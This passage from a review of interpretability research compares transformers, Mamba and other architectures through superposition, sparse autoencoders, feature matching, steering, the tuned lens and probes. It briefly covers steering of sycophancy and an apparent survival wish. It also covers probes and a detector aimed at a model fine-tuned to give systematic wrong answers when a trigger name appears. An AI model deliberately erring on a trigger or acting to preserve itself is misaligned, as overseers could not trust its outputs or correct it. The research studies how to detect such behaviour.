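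None of this was possible in InceptionV1, because the nonlinear function after every layer prevents such an expansion. The new architecture therefore made one part of the work easier. But the method covered only part of a real transformer. Elhage and colleagues left out the MLPs, which hold about two thirds of the parameters, and wrote that understanding them would take the approach of the InceptionV1 project, which was to find out what each neuron represents, how the network computes it and what uses it.

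### Neurons with several meanings

That approach works less well when neurons respond to unrelated things. Olah and colleagues point out that if a neuron with five meanings connects to another with five meanings, the weight between them represents 25 possible connections that can't be considered separately. This was a serious problem in InceptionV1, though many of its neurons could still be understood individually. In language models, neurons with one clear meaning were rare.

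Elhage and colleagues could seldom even form a hypothesis about what a neuron in a transformer's MLP did, except for some neurons about 5 per cent of the way through the model that responded to clusters of similar short phrases. They had reasons to expect more success. An MLP typically has four times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions, which should leave more room for each feature to have its own neuron. Its nonlinear function also acts on each neuron separately, which should encourage features to line up with neurons. Earlier success in interpreting InceptionV1's neurons was a poor guide to these results.

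Olah's June 2022 note, *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*, compares a network's weights to a compiled computer program, its architecture to the machine that runs the program, and its activations to the machine's memory. Someone trying to understand the program has to divide the memory into variables and work out what each one stands for. Features are the variables of a neural network, and attention-only models are a special case in which researchers can get by without them. The comparison also suggests that researchers who move to a new architecture, like engineers who move to a new processor, have to learn new instructions but still have to find the variables. It leaves open whether the new machine is running a similar program, which is the question behind the universality hypothesis.

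The problem of finding the variables became the subject of a separate project. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, set out to create superposition in a network small enough to understand completely. The network receives a list $x$ of feature strengths, squeezes it into fewer numbers and tries to recover the original list:

$$h = Wx, \qquad y = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^{\top}h + b)$$

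One experiment gave a network five features of differing importance and only two dimensions to store them in. When all the features were usually present, the network stored the two most important ones in a dimension each and did not store the rest. When each feature was absent 80 per cent of the time, it stored four of them in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90 per cent it stored all five, spread out like the corners of a pentagon.

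A simplified version of the pentagon, with five directions of length 1 spaced 72 degrees apart, shows why rarity matters. If only feature 1 is present, with strength 1, multiplying by $W^{\top}$ gives 1 for that feature, 0.31 for each neighbour and −0.81 for the other two. Adding a bias of −0.31 and applying the ReLU gives 0.69 for feature 1 and zero for the rest. The output is nonzero only for the correct feature, though it understates that feature's strength.

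If features 1 and 3 are both present, each receives 1 − 0.81 = 0.19, which the bias and the ReLU reduce to zero. Feature 2, which lies between them, receives 0.31 from each, and the bias lowers the total from 0.62 to 0.31. The output therefore contains feature 2, which is absent, and neither of the features that are present. Such errors do little harm if the two features hardly ever occur together, so storing all five is then worthwhile.

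This small network has no convolutions or attention. It shows superposition with only sparse features, fewer dimensions than features, and a nonlinear function to filter out interference. That helps explain why superposition carried over from image networks to transformers more easily than the methods did. The toy model doesn't prove that superposition is why neurons in large models are confusing, and *Toy Models of Superposition* says it is "very unclear" what to generalise to real networks. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) still uses the model, now with every feature equally important, to study when a network stores all its features and when it drops some.

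The 2022 work also explained when it makes sense to study single neurons. Rotating a transformer's residual stream and adjusting every matrix that reads from it or writes to it leaves the model's behavior unchanged, so no single coordinate of the stream is special. In InceptionV1 and in a transformer's MLP, a nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately, so it is reasonable to start by looking at one neuron at a time, even if this often fails. For the residual stream, researchers needed a method that finds directions.

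### Sparse autoencoders go back to InceptionV1

The sparse autoencoder met this need. It originated outside both architectures, since Barez and colleagues trace it to decades of research on sparse coding, an older way of splitting up data on the same principle. By 2023, several teams had used it or related methods to extract features from language models. In 2024, Liv Gorton of Cellware Labs applied it to the first five layers of InceptionV1 that the earlier project had studied. Gorton recorded activations at ten positions in each training image, trained the autoencoders on a total of 5 billion activations, and gave each autoencoder two to eight times as many features as there were neurons.

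In 2020, Cammarata and colleagues noticed angles at which no curve neuron in InceptionV1 responded strongly. They thought that "double curve" neurons, which respond to curves in two quite different orientations, helped to fill the gaps. In *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, Gorton found features for several of these angles. The features were spread across neurons, so studying one neuron at a time would not have revealed them.

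One double curve neuron broke down mainly into two ordinary curve detectors and a feature that still responded to both curves. Gorton suspected that the double feature was an error by the autoencoder, and trained two more autoencoders with a stronger penalty for using many features. The double feature shrank and the two single ones grew. This result is consistent with Gorton's suspicion, but it doesn't fully establish which features the network uses, because the penalty influences which features an autoencoder finds.

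The autoencoders also helped explain neurons unrelated to curves. One neuron in the second layer, which the earlier researchers could not categorise, contributed to several features, including brightness gradients at different angles and colour contrast. Another neuron responded to boundaries with fur on one side, and the autoencoder separated it into a general boundary detector and a detector for fur boundaries.

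Most of InceptionV1's layers consist of parallel branches with filters of different sizes, and Gorton found that features can spread across these branches. Gorton had trained the first autoencoders for two of the layers on a single branch each, because each feature seemed likely to sit in the branch that suited it best. Later autoencoders, trained on all the branches of a layer together, contained no feature that lay wholly in the branch with 5 by 5 filters, and even the most concentrated had only about 80 per cent of its positive weight there. Curve detectors were among the most concentrated, which agrees with what researchers had found from neurons alone.

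Gorton offers these results as examples but does not measure how common such improvements are. They are convincing mostly because of the work from 2020. Gorton tested the new features with the same kind of drawn curves, the same plots of response against angle, and feature visualisation. The curve detectors were probably the best understood neurons in the network, so there was a known answer to compare the autoencoder's output with. Few such answers existed for language models. The months spent on ten neurons thus had an unforeseeable use as a test of a tool that came from work on another architecture.

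Work on language models also helped the study of image networks. Neurons with several meanings had blocked the original study of InceptionV1, and researchers got past this problem with sparse autoencoders only after the field had moved on to language models. Sparse coding already existed, so someone might have applied it to InceptionV1 without studying language models first, but the people who had studied that network in such depth did not. *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders* (2025) continues the study of branches and concludes that InceptionV1 as a whole still needs more work, perhaps with automated methods.

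### Who made the move

Author lists only partly support the objection that features and circuits carried over from image networks to language models because the same few people moved between them and kept their vocabulary. The 2021 transformer paper had 25 authors, of whom only Olah had also co-written *Zoom In*. Shan Carter, another *Zoom In* author, appears with Olah in a notice about jobs on Anthropic's interpretability team in the company's *Circuits Updates* (2024). Researchers who had not worked on the InceptionV1 papers also found the concepts useful. Hoagy Cunningham and four colleagues, for instance, reported interpretable features in language models in 2023.

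A harder version of the objection to answer is that some of these ideas were familiar to people who studied language long before 2020. Researchers had found meaningful directions in word vectors, so that subtracting "man" from "king" and adding "woman" gives roughly "queen". Others had found single neurons in recurrent text models that tracked quotation marks or line length. The field might have come to think of features as directions even if it had never studied InceptionV1. The history shows that these ideas work on both kinds of network, but not that anyone needed years of work on images to reach them.

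The best first-hand evidence about skill is the statement of contributions in the 2021 paper by Elhage and colleagues. It credits Olah, the one contributor with long experience of InceptionV1, with developing the framework's foundational ideas, discovering induction heads, writing the first draft and leading the project. But people without that background also contributed important ideas. Nelson Elhage found neurons that seemed to clear old information out of the residual stream, and Catherine Olsson characterised dozens of neurons and heads. Neel Nanda, who improved the account of how heads combine, had come to Anthropic after a series of research internships, according to AXRP (2023), a podcast on AI safety research. The group developed the framework together over about a year. Olah's experience may have guided the newcomers, or they may have been capable people who learned quickly.

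The interpretability researcher Stefan Heimersheim has said that image models seemed much easier to interpret than language models. Few neurons in language models have a clear meaning, which supports his view. It also makes the shift from image models to language models a weaker test of whether deep study of one architecture yields insights that carry over to others.

But working with images may not be what made InceptionV1 easy to understand. Vision transformers also process images, and *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* describes them as substantially harder to understand than convolutional networks, because their neurons more often mix unrelated concepts and attention makes the flow of information harder to follow. Sparse autoencoders helped here too. Sixteen people from outside the field judged the autoencoders' features more interpretable than the neurons,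 without knowing which were which. Tracing circuits took more adaptation. Most circuit studies of language models use short prompts, but an image gives a vision transformer hundreds of tokens, so the researchers averaged each feature over all the tokens and followed only the residual stream.

Part of the difficulty therefore seems to come from the transformer design. If so, some of what made InceptionV1 approachable depended on its architecture, and researchers lost it when they switched to transformers. They also switched before they fully understood InceptionV1. In 2020, Olah and colleagues wrote that they had "only scratched the surface of understanding a single vision model", so the switch could not show whether fully understanding one network makes the next one easier to understand.

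## How alike two trained models are, within one architecture and across two

Comparing two networks with different architectures trained on the same text isolates the effect of architecture better than comparing InceptionV1 with language models. The comparison needs a baseline, because two transformers also differ from each other. If findings about one transformer often don't hold for another, a finding that doesn't hold for Mamba may have little to do with Mamba's design.

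### What it means for two models to share a mechanism

The order of the attention heads within a transformer layer is arbitrary, so training can put a given job in any of them. What the fifth head of layer 3 does in one model is no guide to what the head in that position does in another. In *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, Trott (2025) therefore proposes five respects in which two mechanisms can be "the same".

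| Kind of correspondence | What the two models have in common |
|---|---|
| Functional | A component does the same job, wherever it is |
| Developmental | The component appears at a similar point in training |
| Positional | It is in the same layer, or at a similar relative depth |
| Relational | It works with other components in the same way |
| Configurational | It occupies a similar region of the space of weights or activations |

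Trott thinks that only function is strictly necessary, and that the other four show how far the likeness extends. Induction heads do well on four of the five. They occur in models of many sizes, form at similar points in training, tend to be at similar relative depths, and work with a head that attends to the previous token.

Trott tested timing and position on these previous-token heads. The models came from Pythia, a family of transformers whose developers released copies saved at many points during training. There were nine versions of each of four sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, and the nine differed only in their random seed, which determines the starting weights and the order of the training data. Trott ran all 36 models on ten English stories at 16 points in training. For each head and each sentence of $n$ tokens, the score was the average attention that a token gave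 to the one just before it:

$$R = \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{i=2}^{n} a_{i,\,i-1}$$

Strong previous-token attention tended to appear after about 1,000 training steps, or 2 billion tokens, and a single curve fitted to all the models explained 95 per cent of the variation. Training curves had an average correlation of 0.99 between models of the same size and 0.95 between models of different sizes. In larger models, previous-token attention rose slightly earlier and more steeply, and reached a higher peak.

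The heads' positions were much less regular. In the smallest models, the strongest heads formed in layer 3 for some seeds and layer 4 for others, and across sizes they tended only loosely towards the middle layers. Someone who has found a previous-token head in one Pythia model can expect to find one in another, and can guess when it formed, but still has to search for it.

Trott chose this case because it was easy. Attending to the previous token is about the simplest thing a head can do, and it is useful to any language model. Curves that all start low, rise once and level off also easily produce high correlations. Trott measured where the heads attend but did not intervene on them, so the experiment does not establish that the models use these heads in the same way.

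### Two kinds of attention

Changing the type of attention seems to matter more than changing the seed. *Architecture, Not Scale* (Venkatesh, 2026) compared three Pythia models, which use standard multi-head attention, with three Qwen2.5 models, which use grouped-query attention. The models had between 160 million and 7 billion parameters. Venkatesh removed attention heads one at a time, starting with the most important, and counted how many removals it took to cut a model's performance on a task by 80 per cent.

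| Task | Removals in Pythia | Removals in Qwen2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Completing "After Mary and John went to the store, John gave a mango to" | 2 to 5 | 1 |
| Continuing a repeated sequence of random tokens | 22 and 28 (the smallest model could not do the task) | 2 to 6 |
| Recalling facts that every model in the family knew | 50 to 135 | 1 |

The Qwen2.5 models also relied on the same heads for easy and hard facts, while the Pythia models did not. Pythia-6.9B broke after 4 removals when tested on all the facts it knew, but only after 93 when tested on the easier facts that the smaller Pythia models also knew. Venkatesh concludes that attention type predicts a circuit's concentration better than model size does.

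Part of the contrast may come from how heads are counted. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, 12 query heads share two sets of keys and values, so disabling one set disrupts six heads at once. Venkatesh attributes the bottleneck to this sharing. In the two larger Qwen2.5 models, the critical heads for both names and facts are in the first layer, which all later layers depend on, so removing them might damage the model in general and not just a circuit for one task. Venkatesh checked that removing a random head from a middle layer was harmless, but a better check would be to remove the first-layer heads and test the model on an unrelated task.

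Another reason for caution is that the paper gives inconsistent figures for how many removals it takes to break factual recall in the smallest Qwen2.5 model (one in some passages, eight in another). The two families also differ in their training data, tokenizer and training recipe, as Venkatesh acknowledges, so only a pair of models identical except for their attention could isolate its effect.

*Convergence Without Understanding* suggests the opposite, because intervening on the single most influential head changed fewer answers in grouped-query models than in multi-head ones. The two papers may not contradict each other, since this one measured changed answers and the other measured lost performance. But they leave unclear which type of attention gives more concentrated circuits. Both suggest that a finding about how many heads a circuit needs may not hold for a transformer with a different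 kind of attention. So even if Mamba spread a task over more or fewer components than GPT-2, that difference would not set it apart from transformers.

### Matching features between Pythia and Mamba

Wang and colleagues (ICLR 2025) made the most careful comparison of features across architectures. They compared Pythia-160M, a transformer, with a 130-million-parameter Mamba model. Both models learned from the same text collection, the Pile, and use the same tokenizer. Pythia has 12 layers and Mamba has 24, because a transformer layer contains two sublayers, attention and an MLP, while a Mamba block combines their functions.

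Wang and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder on the residual stream after every layer of both models. This gave them about 295,000 features for Pythia and 590,000 for Mamba. They then ran both models on the same million tokens of web text and recorded how strongly each feature fired on each token. Every feature now had a list of a million numbers. For each Pythia feature $i$, they calculated the correlation between its list and that of every Mamba feature $j$, and kept the highest:

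$$\rho_i = \max_j \; \mathrm{corr}\left(v_i^{\text{Pythia}},\, v_j^{\text{Mamba}}\right)$$

A score of 1 means that the two features rise and fall together across the whole text.

The average score was 0.74. That number is hard to interpret alone because training is partly random and no two runs produce exactly the same features. Wang and colleagues therefore repeated the matching on more similar pairs. They matched Pythia with a second Pythia model trained from a different seed, and they also matched two sets of autoencoders trained on a single Pythia model.

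| What they compared | Average best correlation |
|---|---|
| Two sets of autoencoders on one Pythia model | 0.81 |
| Two Pythia models with different seeds | 0.76 |
| Pythia and Mamba | 0.74 |
| Pythia's MLP neurons and the nearest equivalent in Mamba | almost zero |

Most of the drop from a perfect score appears before the language model changes at all. Retraining the model lowers the average by another 0.05, and changing the architecture lowers it by only 0.02 more. An average could hide large differences that cancel out, so Wang and colleagues also compared features one by one. For more than 60 per cent of Pythia's features, the best match in Mamba was about as good as the best match in the second Pythia model. For 90 per cent, the difference between the two scores fell between −0.22 and 0.14, so some features match noticeably worse in Mamba.

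How similar two models appear depends heavily on the method of comparison. A researcher who compared these models neuron by neuron would have concluded that they had nothing in common.

Matching features also appeared in a similar order. A feature in layer 4 of Pythia's 12 most often had its match around layer 8 of Mamba's 24. The correspondence was not exact, because a larger share of Mamba's early layers is used for simple features. Wang and colleagues got nearly the same results, with slightly lower scores, when they replaced Mamba with RWKV, another recurrent language model.

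The comparison slightly favours Mamba, so the gap of 0.02 may be a little too small. Mamba's 24 autoencoders supplied twice as many candidates as the second Pythia model's 12, and the best candidate in a larger set tends to be better. The extra candidates probably add less than their number suggests, because neighbouring layers contain many of the same features.

### Why simple features match best

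More than 30 per cent of Pythia's features had a match in Mamba with a correlation above 0.95. Wang and colleagues read through examples and found that these were mostly very simple features that fire on single tokens, such as digits, punctuation marks or word endings. To check this, they had GPT-4o rate the complexity of each feature from the ten passages that activated it most. Simpler features tended to match better.

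Both models receive the same tokens. If each has a feature that is on only for the token "7", the two features' activations will be nearly identical however the models work internally. Such a feature takes little computation, because the vector that enters the first layer already contains the token's identity.

Complex features, such as one for return statements in computer code, leave more room for variation. Suppose that two features fire on exactly the same four tokens in a long text, one with strengths 1, 2, 3 and 4 and the other with strengths 4, 3, 2 and 1. Since both are zero almost everywhere, their correlation is close to

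$$\frac{1\cdot4 + 2\cdot3 + 3\cdot2 + 4\cdot1}{1^2+2^2+3^2+4^2} = \frac{20}{30} \approx 0.67$$

They match completely on where the concept occurs but score well below the digit detectors. Wang and colleagues found that most matches between complex features scored between 0.3 and 0.8. Features that scored below about 0.2 usually had no pattern a person could recognise.

The average of 0.74 therefore depends heavily on how many simple features the dictionaries contain. It is good evidence that both models represent words, parts of words and punctuation, as most people would have expected. A middling score for a complex feature could mean that the models represent the same concept with different emphasis, or that they represent two related concepts.

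Comparing each feature's score in Mamba with its score in the second Pythia model helps control for complexity, which lowers both scores. But a digit detector scores close to 1 in both comparisons, so the difference is almost bound to be close to zero, and features like this make up part of the reassuring 60 per cent. Measuring the difference among complex features alone would be a stronger test. Those features also matter most to someone who hopes to recognise deception in a model with a new architecture.

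Features in two models can match perfectly in activity even if the models compute them differently or use them for different purposes. Wang and colleagues traced one circuit in both models and found a similar algorithm, but *Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks* (2026) reports that only 5 per cent of features were transferable between architectures.

### How repeatable the features are

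The score of 0.81 for two sets of autoencoders on one model is a ceiling for the other comparisons, and stricter tests suggest the ceiling may be lower. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two autoencoders on the same MLP layer of Pythia-160M, with the same data in the same order, so that only the random starting weights differed. They paired the features one to one and counted a pair as shared if both its encoder vectors and its decoder vectors had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7, where 1 means the vectors point the same way.

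Only 42 per cent of the features met this standard. In Llama 3 8B, with a dictionary of 131,000 features, the figure was 30 per cent. When Paulo and Belrose trained nine autoencoders on the Pythia layer, about 35 per cent of the features in each appeared in none of the other eight. Many of these had a clear meaning, such as abbreviated country names in court citations. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a useful way to divide up the activations but not a complete list of the features a model uses.

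This does not overturn the results of Wang and colleagues, who used ReLU autoencoders. Paulo and Belrose found these more stable than the newer kind they mainly studied. But it does mean that a Pythia feature with no counterpart in Mamba's dictionary is not necessarily missing from Mamba. The autoencoder may have divided up the same activity differently.

In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) estimated how likely each feature was to reappear in an independently trained autoencoder. They found that the stable features carried most of the information needed to reconstruct the activations and predict the next token. The unstable features had little effect individually and mostly responded to rare, superficial patterns in the text, but as a group they reflected low-dimensional subspaces that recurred from run to run. An average that counts every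 feature equally may therefore understate how similar two models are in the parts that matter most, and comparing subspaces might be fairer than comparing single features.

### A reported match of 99.98 per cent

*Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers* (Nagaraj, Oruganti and colleagues, 2026) reports much closer agreement. It compares Mamba-130M with Pythia-70M on 10 million tokens of Wikipedia and describes 99.98 per cent of Mamba's features as strongly aligned with a feature in Pythia, though this figure is much weaker evidence of similarity than it sounds.

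Nagaraj and colleagues recorded only whether each feature was on or off at each token, and counted any activation above zero as on. They then scored pairs of features with the Jaccard similarity, which divides the number of tokens where both are on by the number where at least one is:

$$J(m,p) = \frac{|A_m \cap A_p|}{|A_m \cup A_p|}$$

The best score for each Mamba feature ranged from 0.234 to 0.412 out of a possible 1. After seeing this range, the researchers classed every feature above 0.35 as aligned, which covered all but three of the 12,288. If two features are each on for 1,000 tokens, a score of 0.35 means they are on together for about 520 tokens, and a score of 0.412, the highest in the study, means about 580.

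No Mamba feature therefore had a close counterpart by this measure. This is odd because Wang and colleagues found near-perfect matches for thousands of simple features in a very similar pair of models. Part of the reason may be that the measure counts every activation above zero, which gives weak activations the same weight as strong ones.

This way of counting can also produce overlap by chance. A Pythia feature that was on for every token would score 0.4 with any Mamba feature that was on for 40 per cent of tokens, whatever either responded to. Nagaraj and colleagues describe their categories as a way of dividing up the observed scores. They did not measure how high unrelated features would score, and leave that to future work.

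Nagaraj and colleagues' explanation of the three exceptions is also speculative. One of these Mamba features responded to slashes in web addresses, hyphens in school grades and capitals in foreign words, while its closest match in Pythia responded only to line breaks after times in tables. They suggest that Mamba's fixed-size state makes it combine unrelated formatting in one feature. But the dictionary they used for Mamba was less than half the size of Pythia's, and they acknowledge that a small dictionary could have the same effect. They also examined only one middle layer of each model. The study adds little to the earlier evidence in either direction.

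### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) propose the bolder idea that networks trained on different data, for different tasks and even on different kinds of input are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name comes from Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only the shadows of real objects. Images and texts are the shadows, and models are supposed to recover the reality behind them. If the hypothesis is right, a model's internal representation depends less on its architecture as models improve.

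Huh and colleagues give three reasons to expect this. Fewer representations are good enough for many tasks than for a few, so general training narrows the options. Larger models are more likely to find the best representation, if there is one. And networks tend to favour simple solutions, perhaps more strongly as they grow. They also prove a result for an idealised world in which every observation, whether an image or a sentence, captures an event completely. There, a family of models that learn which observations occur together will all arrive at the same measure of similarity between two events $a$ and $b$, up to a constant:

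$$K(a,b) = \log\frac{P(a,b)}{P(a)\,P(b)}$$

This measures how much more often the events occur together than they would by chance. The network's layers do not appear in the proof, but the proof relies on a strong assumption. A caption leaves out most of what is in a picture, and a picture can't easily express a belief in freedom of speech.

Huh and colleagues compared vision models with language models on 1,024 captioned images from Wikipedia. A vision model turned each image into a vector, and a language model did the same for each caption. For each image-caption pair, they found the ten pairs with the nearest image vectors and the ten with the nearest caption vectors, then calculated the share that appeared in both lists. Better language models had more overlap with vision models. But the highest score was only 0.16, fewer than two neighbours in ten, and they left open whether this counts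 as strong agreement.

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) showed in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that some similarity scores rise with model size even when the representations are unrelated. For measures such as CKA, the score expected by chance grows with the ratio of dimensions to samples. Researchers also usually report the best score over all pairs of layers, and deeper models have more pairs, which makes a high score by chance more likely. To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions many times and measured how far the real score exceeded the shuffled ones.

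After this correction, the correlation between a language model's ability and its CKA similarity to vision models fell from 0.86 to 0.45. When similarity was measured by shared nearest neighbours, the correlation stayed near 0.85. Gröger and colleagues therefore propose a weaker hypothesis, named after Aristotle, that models come to agree on which items are close to each other but not on the overall geometry. Chance similarity could also inflate CKA scores between language models, including those in *Convergence Without Understanding*, though it can hardly explain the large gap that paper found between the earlier and later layers.

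Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, also challenged the evidence from neighbours. Among only 1,024 items, the nearest neighbour of a picture of a car may be any other vehicle. Among millions, the vision model can find a car in the same pose, while the language model finds a caption about the same make. When the researchers enlarged the collection to 15 million items, agreement on the ten nearest neighbours fell from 0.135 to 0.008. Agreement stayed stable only when the neighbourhood grew in proportion to the collection. They conclude that vision and language models share broad categories but arrange the details differently. They also found that recent language models no longer follow the upward trend on tests of reasoning.

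*From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) replies that the drop is at least partly an effect of scale, because ten neighbours out of millions is a much stricter standard than ten out of a thousand. However, in Koepke and colleagues' control, pairs of vision models and pairs of language models still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 under the same standard.

Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, partly restore support for the trend. Across 21 language models, the correlation between general knowledge and agreement with a vision model was 0.46 with Wikipedia's short, noisy captions and 0.66 with detailed captions written by people. It was still 0.59 when they shortened the detailed captions to a tenth of their length, so caption quality seems to matter more than length. Agreement did not rise significantly with skill at mathematics.

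Researchers still dispute what exactly converges. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) argues that Gröger and colleagues changed two things at once when they compared neighbours with overall geometry. The paper links all the items in each model into a single tree by the shortest possible connections, then counts the links that two models share. Agreement on these links also grew with the models' capability, although the tree spans the whole collection. Agreement weakened when the links also had to match in length. On this account, models converge on which items belong together, both nearby and across the whole collection, but much less on the distances between them.

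Models that process the same kind of input are far more alike than an image model and a text model, and both sides of the dispute over images and text use such same-input pairs as a control. Herbst and colleagues found that these pairs share about half of their nearest neighbours. Koepke and colleagues report that six language models from different families agreed at 0.94 to 0.98 on how to order similar items. These figures are more relevant to the question of architecture than the dispute itself, because a successor to the transformer would presumably also learn from text. But the experiments were not designed to vary the architecture, so the match between Pythia and Mamba remains the more direct evidence.

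*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that it is not enough to show that models converge on similar internal structures, because the similarity may reflect spurious correlations in the data. It suggests studying what models do with their representations in actual tasks.

### From small models to frontier models

Most of the detailed comparisons use tiny models such as Pythia-160M. Nemotron 3 Ultra, one of the largest open hybrids, is more than 3,000 times as large. Whether results from tiny models apply to the largest systems depends on whether models become more or less alike as they grow.

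The Platonic Representation Hypothesis predicts that models become more alike as they get larger, so small models would give a conservative estimate of how alike large ones are. Trott's results fit this prediction, since the training curves of two different-sized models were more similar when both models were larger. But the largest model had only 410 million parameters, and Trott compared only one simple kind of attention head.

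Other results point in the opposite direction or suggest sudden changes. Paulo and Belrose found that two autoencoders shared a smaller fraction of their features in Llama 3 8B than in Pythia-160M, but they also used a larger dictionary for Llama, which by itself lowers the overlap. Within the Qwen2.5 family, Venkatesh found that the most important heads for recalling facts moved from layer 4 to the first layer somewhere between 0.5 billion and 1.5 billion parameters, so a researcher who had studied only the smallest model would have looked for them in the wrong layer of the larger models.

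Small models also have fewer of the features that would make the best test. Much of what Pythia-160M and Mamba-130M share concerns individual tokens, which any language model needs to represent. Features for planning, or for what a user believes, are more likely to appear in larger models, and the comparison of the two small models doesn't show whether a transformer and a recurrent model would represent such features alike.

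The use of matched pairs also limits the results. Wang and colleagues used models with the same training text and tokenizer to isolate the effect of architecture, but developers who adopt a new architecture usually also change the data, the tokenizer and the later stages of training that turn a text predictor into an assistant. Trott adds that the models available for study are not a representative sample of possible models, because companies and researchers built them for their own purposes. The next frontier model may therefore differ from the last by much more than the gap between 0.76 and 0.74 suggests, even if its architecture accounts for little of the difference.

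## Steering, probing and fact editing tried on recurrent models

Feature matching suggests that Pythia and Mamba respond to similar things in a text. Controlling a new model, or checking what it knows, also requires tools that work on it. Several teams have tested tools developed for transformers on recurrent language models. Tools that need only a residual stream worked with almost no changes. To use tools aimed at attention heads or MLPs, researchers first had to decide which part of the recurrent model to treat as the counterpart, and that choice sometimes affected what they found.

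### Steering vectors

The refusal directions that Armstrong and colleagues moved between transformers are one kind of steering vector, and others promote or suppress different behaviours. Paulo, Marshall and Belrose (2024), in *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?*, tried a version called contrastive activation addition on Mamba and on RWKV, another recurrent family. The method starts from pairs of prompts that contain the same two-option question. In one prompt the chosen letter, A or B, shows the behaviour, and in the other it doesn't. The vector for layer $\ell$ is the difference between the average streams at the position of that letter:

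$$v_\ell = \mathbb{E}[h_\ell \mid \text{behaviour}] - \mathbb{E}[h_\ell \mid \text{no behaviour}]$$

Researchers multiply the vector by a number, usually between −3 and 3, and add it to the stream while the model runs, a procedure that does not involve attention. A negative multiplier should suppress the behaviour.

The fairest comparison was between Mamba 2.8B and BTLM-3B, a transformer trained on the same text collection. Paulo and colleagues fine-tuned both on the same chat data and tested seven behaviours, including sycophancy, refusal and an apparent wish to survive. The largest shift in probability was about 0.15 in Mamba, for survival, and 0.2 in BTLM, for hallucination. These figures can't be compared directly, because they are for different behaviours and each comes from the layer where steering worked best. Steering had moderate effects on both models but hardly changed sycophancy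 in either.

Among larger models, steering shifted RWKV-v5 7B less than Llama 2 7B on some behaviours, but more predictably. Llama 2's shift sometimes reversed direction as the steering multiplier grew.

The results did not support Paulo and colleagues' expectation that recurrent models would be easier to steer because all the information such a model retains has to fit into a small state. The team then applied the same formula to the state and added the resulting vector there. This "state steering" also changed the behaviour of both recurrent models. Combining it with ordinary steering usually helped slightly more, but the gain was less than the sum of the two effects, perhaps because a change to the residual stream already reaches the state.

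In one demonstration, they computed a state vector from the instructions "Use French" and "Write in English". They added it to RWKV's state once, just before the reply, and the model told a story about dogs in French. With ordinary steering, they had to add the vector at every position as the text grew. Steering, a method from transformers, thus led to a variant that transformers can't use in the same form because they have no fixed-size state to edit.

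### The tuned lens

Each layer only adds to the residual stream, so a researcher can stop partway through the network and convert the stream straight into scores for the next token. This is the logit lens. Its early readings are often poor, because the middle layers may not arrange information in the way the final step expects. The tuned lens adds a learned correction for each layer:

$$\mathrm{scores}_\ell = W_U\,\mathrm{Norm}(T_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell)$$

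Training adjusts the matrix $T_\ell$ and the vector $b_\ell$ until the early prediction resembles the model's final one. The logit lens is the special case in which $T_\ell$ is the identity matrix and $b_\ell$ is zero.

The tuned lens relies on blocks that normalise their input and add their output to the residual stream, as the blocks in Mamba, RWKV and most recent transformers do. Paulo and colleagues trained tuned lenses for three sizes of Mamba and for a 3-billion-parameter RWKV-v4. As in transformers, the tuned lens predicted the next token better than the logit lens at every layer, and its predictions improved with depth.

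Mamba's earliest layers gave worse readings than those of the other models, and the lens often returned the current token instead of the next one. Paulo and colleagues attribute this to Mamba's use of the same matrix to turn tokens into vectors and vectors into scores, which means that a vector the layers have barely changed decodes to the input token. Sharing the matrix is unrelated to recurrence, and some transformers, including GPT-2, do it too. A researcher who compared only Mamba and Pythia could easily have mistaken the effect for a difference between recurrence and attention.

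The tuned lens drew on earlier work showing that simple linear readouts could recover predictions from the intermediate layers of ResNet image classifiers. Reading predictions from intermediate layers has therefore worked on convolutional, attention-based and recurrent networks.

### Probes for an answer the model withholds

A linear probe is a weighted sum of the numbers in the residual stream, trained to indicate some fact, such as whether a statement is true. Paulo and colleagues fine-tuned Mamba and BTLM on eleven tasks so that each model answered correctly when the prompt contained "Alice" and made systematic errors when it contained "Bob". They trained probes on easy questions with "Alice" and tested them on hard questions with "Bob", to imitate a situation in which people can check a model's easy answers but not its hard ones.

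The score is AUROC, the chance that the probe ranks a randomly chosen true case above a randomly chosen false one. Guessing gives 0.5. Six ways of training the probe averaged between 0.71 and 0.78 on Mamba. On the transformer, BTLM, the task-by-task results average between 0.66 and 0.75. For one kind of probe, the paper's summary makes Mamba's lead look larger by listing 0.52 for BTLM, although the task-by-task results average about 0.7.

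These averages combine very different probe scores across tasks, from about 0.98 on sentiment to close to 0.5 on modular addition and squaring. On modular addition, Mamba did little better than chance even with Alice in the prompt, so it had hardly any knowledge for a probe to find. On squaring, it had a fair amount of knowledge that the probes missed. A separate detector, meant to flag when a model had switched to Bob's behaviour, worked slightly less well on Mamba (0.76 to 0.82) than on BTLM (0.81 to 0.85).

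Steering vectors, the tuned lens and probes all treat a network as a series of vectors, regardless of how the network computes them. They can therefore be used across architectures, but for the same reason their success is weak evidence that Mamba and a transformer compute in similar ways. Paulo and colleagues left circuit-finding methods for later work.

### Editing a fact

ROME, the technique for changing one fact in a model's weights, depends more on the parts of the network. It treats a weight matrix $W$ as a memory in which an input vector, the key $k$, retrieves the value $Wk$. Suppose that a researcher wants a model to complete "Emmanuel Macron is the President of" with "England". ROME records the key $k_*$ that reaches the matrix at the last token of the name. It then searches for a value $v_*$ that would make the model answer "England" while changing its other answers as little as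 possible. Finally it adds a matrix $\Delta$ to $W$:

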